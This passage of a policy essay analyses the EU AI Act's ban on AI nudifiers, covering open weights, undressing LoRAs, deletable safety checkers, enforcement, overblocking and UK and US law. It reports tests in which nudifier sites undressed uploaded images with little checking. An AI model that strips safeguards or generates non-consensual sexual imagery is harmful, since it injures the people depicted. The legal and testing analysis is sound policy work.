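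Whether the ban covers open weights released on their own depends, like the marking duty, on whether a model without the software to run it is an "AI system". A developer who uploads only the weights can argue that it isn't and that the ban doesn't apply. That argument is weaker if the developer also supplies a program that runs the model or a demo page where visitors can edit photographs. A company would take a considerable legal risk if it used one of the models that failed Bouchaud and Semenzin's undressing test to run a website for European users without a filter.

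If the developer has released a system, the next question is what counts as a "significant technical modification". Writing a cleverer prompt clearly doesn't, and training the model for days on new pictures probably does. Two common steps fall in between. One is deleting a safety checker, which is so easy that a checker is unlikely to be enough protection on its own if anyone can remove it. The other is loading someone else's LoRA, which is harder to classify because it takes only a few clicks but changes the weights and can add a new ability. If "significant" refers to the user's effort, loading a LoRA doesn't qualify, and developers would have to make their models resist add-ons, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If it refers to the change in the model, developers mainly have to protect the version they released. The second reading fits better with a law that requires reasonable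 safeguards.

The undressing LoRA has the clearest purpose, but it can't produce a picture without a base model. Alexandersson says that its maker counts as the provider of a prohibited system and that sharing the file in the EU is illegal, but a few lines earlier he says it isn't obvious whether the ban covers distributing weights. His earlier statement is safer. The AI Act also defines supply on the market as something done in the course of a commercial activity, even if the product is free, so a hobbyist who uploads a LoRA for fun may not meet that definition. Once a company builds the LoRA into a nudifier, neither doubt applies and the company is responsible.

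### Is the law too vague?

A developer could reasonably complain that whether it faces a fine of tens of millions of euros depends on the words "adequate", "reproducible" and "significant", none of which has a settled meaning. The European Commission published draft guidelines only on the day the ban took effect, and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore had to comply before the guidelines were final, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

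The law's terms are broad partly on purpose. A law that named particular filters or set a permitted failure rate would soon be out of date, and companies could design their products to pass the test and do nothing more. The vagueness matters little for nudifiers, because their purpose is obvious, and most for open-weight developers. The final guidelines should therefore give examples of what counts as a system and specify whether loading a LoRA is a significant modification. Until then, a regulator could fairly start with the clear cases.

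### The first day of the ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, an Indicator article by Mantzarlis (2026) and Benjamin Shultz, reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total.

The journalists then uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it on content grounds. Eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution was to ask users to confirm, with a checkbox or a pop-up, that they had consent.

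The person in the picture didn't exist, so the test produced no NCII, but it also can't prove what the sites would have done with a real photograph. Some sites could conceivably have let the picture through because they recognised it as synthetic. It is much more likely that they check very little, because a site that verified the depicted person's consent would have had to ask for proof. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how nudifiers process uploads, or legally protecting tests that use real photographs donated for the purpose. Donated photographs would settle the question easily, and donors could limit their consent to the test.

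At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. In such cases, the EU can act more easily against the site than against the model's developer, because the site offers a finished system and advertises what it does.

### Can anyone enforce it?

A test on the first day is weak evidence of how the ban will work after a year, but enforcement does face obstacles. Small companies outside Europe run many of the nudifiers, and these companies can change their name and address within days. Köver reports that Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has received just over 40 new staff positions for its work on the AI Act, which covers far more than nudifiers.

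Some of the sites that help people find nudifiers aren't AI systems. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. But only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of them live on a site, about 3 percent of the women. Another common form of exposure, affecting 22 members, was a "gateway" page that put a politician's biography or portrait next to links to AI tools. These pages don't generate images themselves, so they seem to fall outside the ban, and Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover them.

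The best reply to the enforcement objection is that regulators can also pressure the companies that nudifiers depend on, many of which have offices in Europe. Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta was running advertisements for the platform behind one of them. On the day the ban began, the European Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudifiers from spreading. Shultz and colleagues go further and propose that search engines automatically remove a domain once authorities seize it, and that payment firms, hosts and domain registrars be required to check who their customers are.

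The Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for AI systems built into very large platforms, which should include Grok on X, while national authorities handle most independent nudifiers. Victims can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. The ban should therefore work fairly well against a company like xAI and more slowly against an anonymous site. It will have little effect on someone who already has a model on their own computer.

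### What about lawful images?

Alexandersson objects that an AI tool can't verify whether someone has consented, so providers who fear enormous fines will block too much. He adds that the same controls could later restrict other kinds of content, and that the EU now regulates what technology can create as well as what people may distribute.

The last point is only partly right. Recital 12 says the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. Whether a provider breaks the ban depends on how it releases a system and what safeguards the system has. In recital 14, the European Union accepts that the bans interfere with freedom of expression but defends them as narrow. They don't cover nudes of invented adults, unrealistic art, or images that the person depicted has agreed to. A separate exception allows medical uses, even when the patient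 is unconscious and can't consent.

The worry about overblocking is better founded. As with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, companies risk fines for allowing too much but not for blocking too much. Most general-purpose services already banned nudity, but artists who work with consenting models and adults who want nude pictures of themselves may have fewer services to choose from. The ban also has no exception for realistic, sexually explicit satire. That loss seems acceptable, since a cartoonist can mock a minister without making a realistic nude image of her.

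Lawmakers would have to amend the Act to cover other kinds of content, and people could oppose the change then. The possibility of such an amendment is a weak reason not to act against fake nudes now.

### Does the ban burden open-source developers?

Köver reports that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by other people. It argued that this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. A university group can't monitor what people do with its model or afford lawyers to advise it on what "adequate" means.

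According to Köver, the new rules make anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its protections, responsible for the result. The Regulation itself is less direct. It protects the original developer by covering only harmful images that are foreseeable without significant technical modification, and by requiring only safeguards that are reasonable for the system in question. How far this protects developers depends on how courts interpret those terms.

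A large company can probably manage the remaining burden, because it can filter, fine-tune and test a model before release without controlling users. If it publishes what it did and how its model performed, it will have evidence that its safeguards were adequate. A small research group has a stronger claim to leniency.

### How Britain and the United States differ

The British government instead wrote a new criminal offence into its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, for anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a tool for creating CSAM. The definition includes any program or electronic information made or adapted for that purpose. A LoRA is electronic information, so prosecutors don't need to argue about whether it is a complete AI system or whether its maker was running a business.

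American states have passed many laws on AI-made sexual images, including Arkansas's Act 827. Most apply to people who make, possess or share the images. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 also prohibits developing or distributing an image generator, but only if it is done with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

| | EU AI Act | British offence | Texas law |
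|---|---|---|---|
| Images covered | NCII and CSAM | CSAM | Unlawful sexual deepfakes and CSAM |
| What makes the tool illegal | Its purpose, or foreseeable misuse without adequate safeguards | It was made or adapted for CSAM | Its developer's or distributor's sole intent |
| Private possession of the tool | Not covered | A crime | Not covered |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Five years in prison | $200,000 per violation |

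The British offence fits an abusive LoRA best, because it covers both the file and the person who keeps it. It doesn't cover a careless developer whose general model can make CSAM but wasn't made for it. The EU's rule on foreseeable misuse can apply to that developer. The Texas test is the easiest to avoid, since a seller can point to any harmless use of the same system.

Britain is also stricter with people who make fake nudes of adults. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create such an image without consent, or to ask someone else to create it, even if nobody shares it. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, by contrast, deals with publication, threats and removal. In California, a law signed in October 2025 lets victims sue companies that knowingly help a nudifier operate, which could include the hosting and payment firms behind these sites.

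US lawmakers have less freedom to ban images of invented children than images of real ones. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography because it covered material that was neither obscene nor made with real children. Prosecutors can still use obscenity law, and the decision doesn't protect images that show an identifiable child.

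### Who may test a generator for CSAM?

The law may require developers to have safeguards but make it a crime to test whether they work. In recital 13, the EU says the ban shouldn't prevent legitimate testing of whether a system complies with it. However, this exception depends on a defence in national law. A developer in a country whose criminal code has no such defence could satisfy the AI Act and still face prosecution for the images its test produced. INHOPE accordingly describes the exception as limited and refers to "authorised testing", so a company shouldn't assume it is free to start testing.

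In November 2025 the British government proposed a clearer arrangement, under which ministers could authorise particular AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the IWF, to test models for CSAM under strict conditions. The same power would cover tests for NCII and extreme pornography. Authorised testers would know in advance that they were safe from prosecution, rather than having to argue a defence in court afterwards. Authorisation would also limit how many people handle the material and make someone accountable for storing and deleting it.

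US federal law gives developers no comparable permission. A state such as Arkansas can exempt testers from its own offences, but not from federal law. A company that relied on a state exemption to generate CSAM, even briefly and only to fix its model, would still risk federal prosecution.
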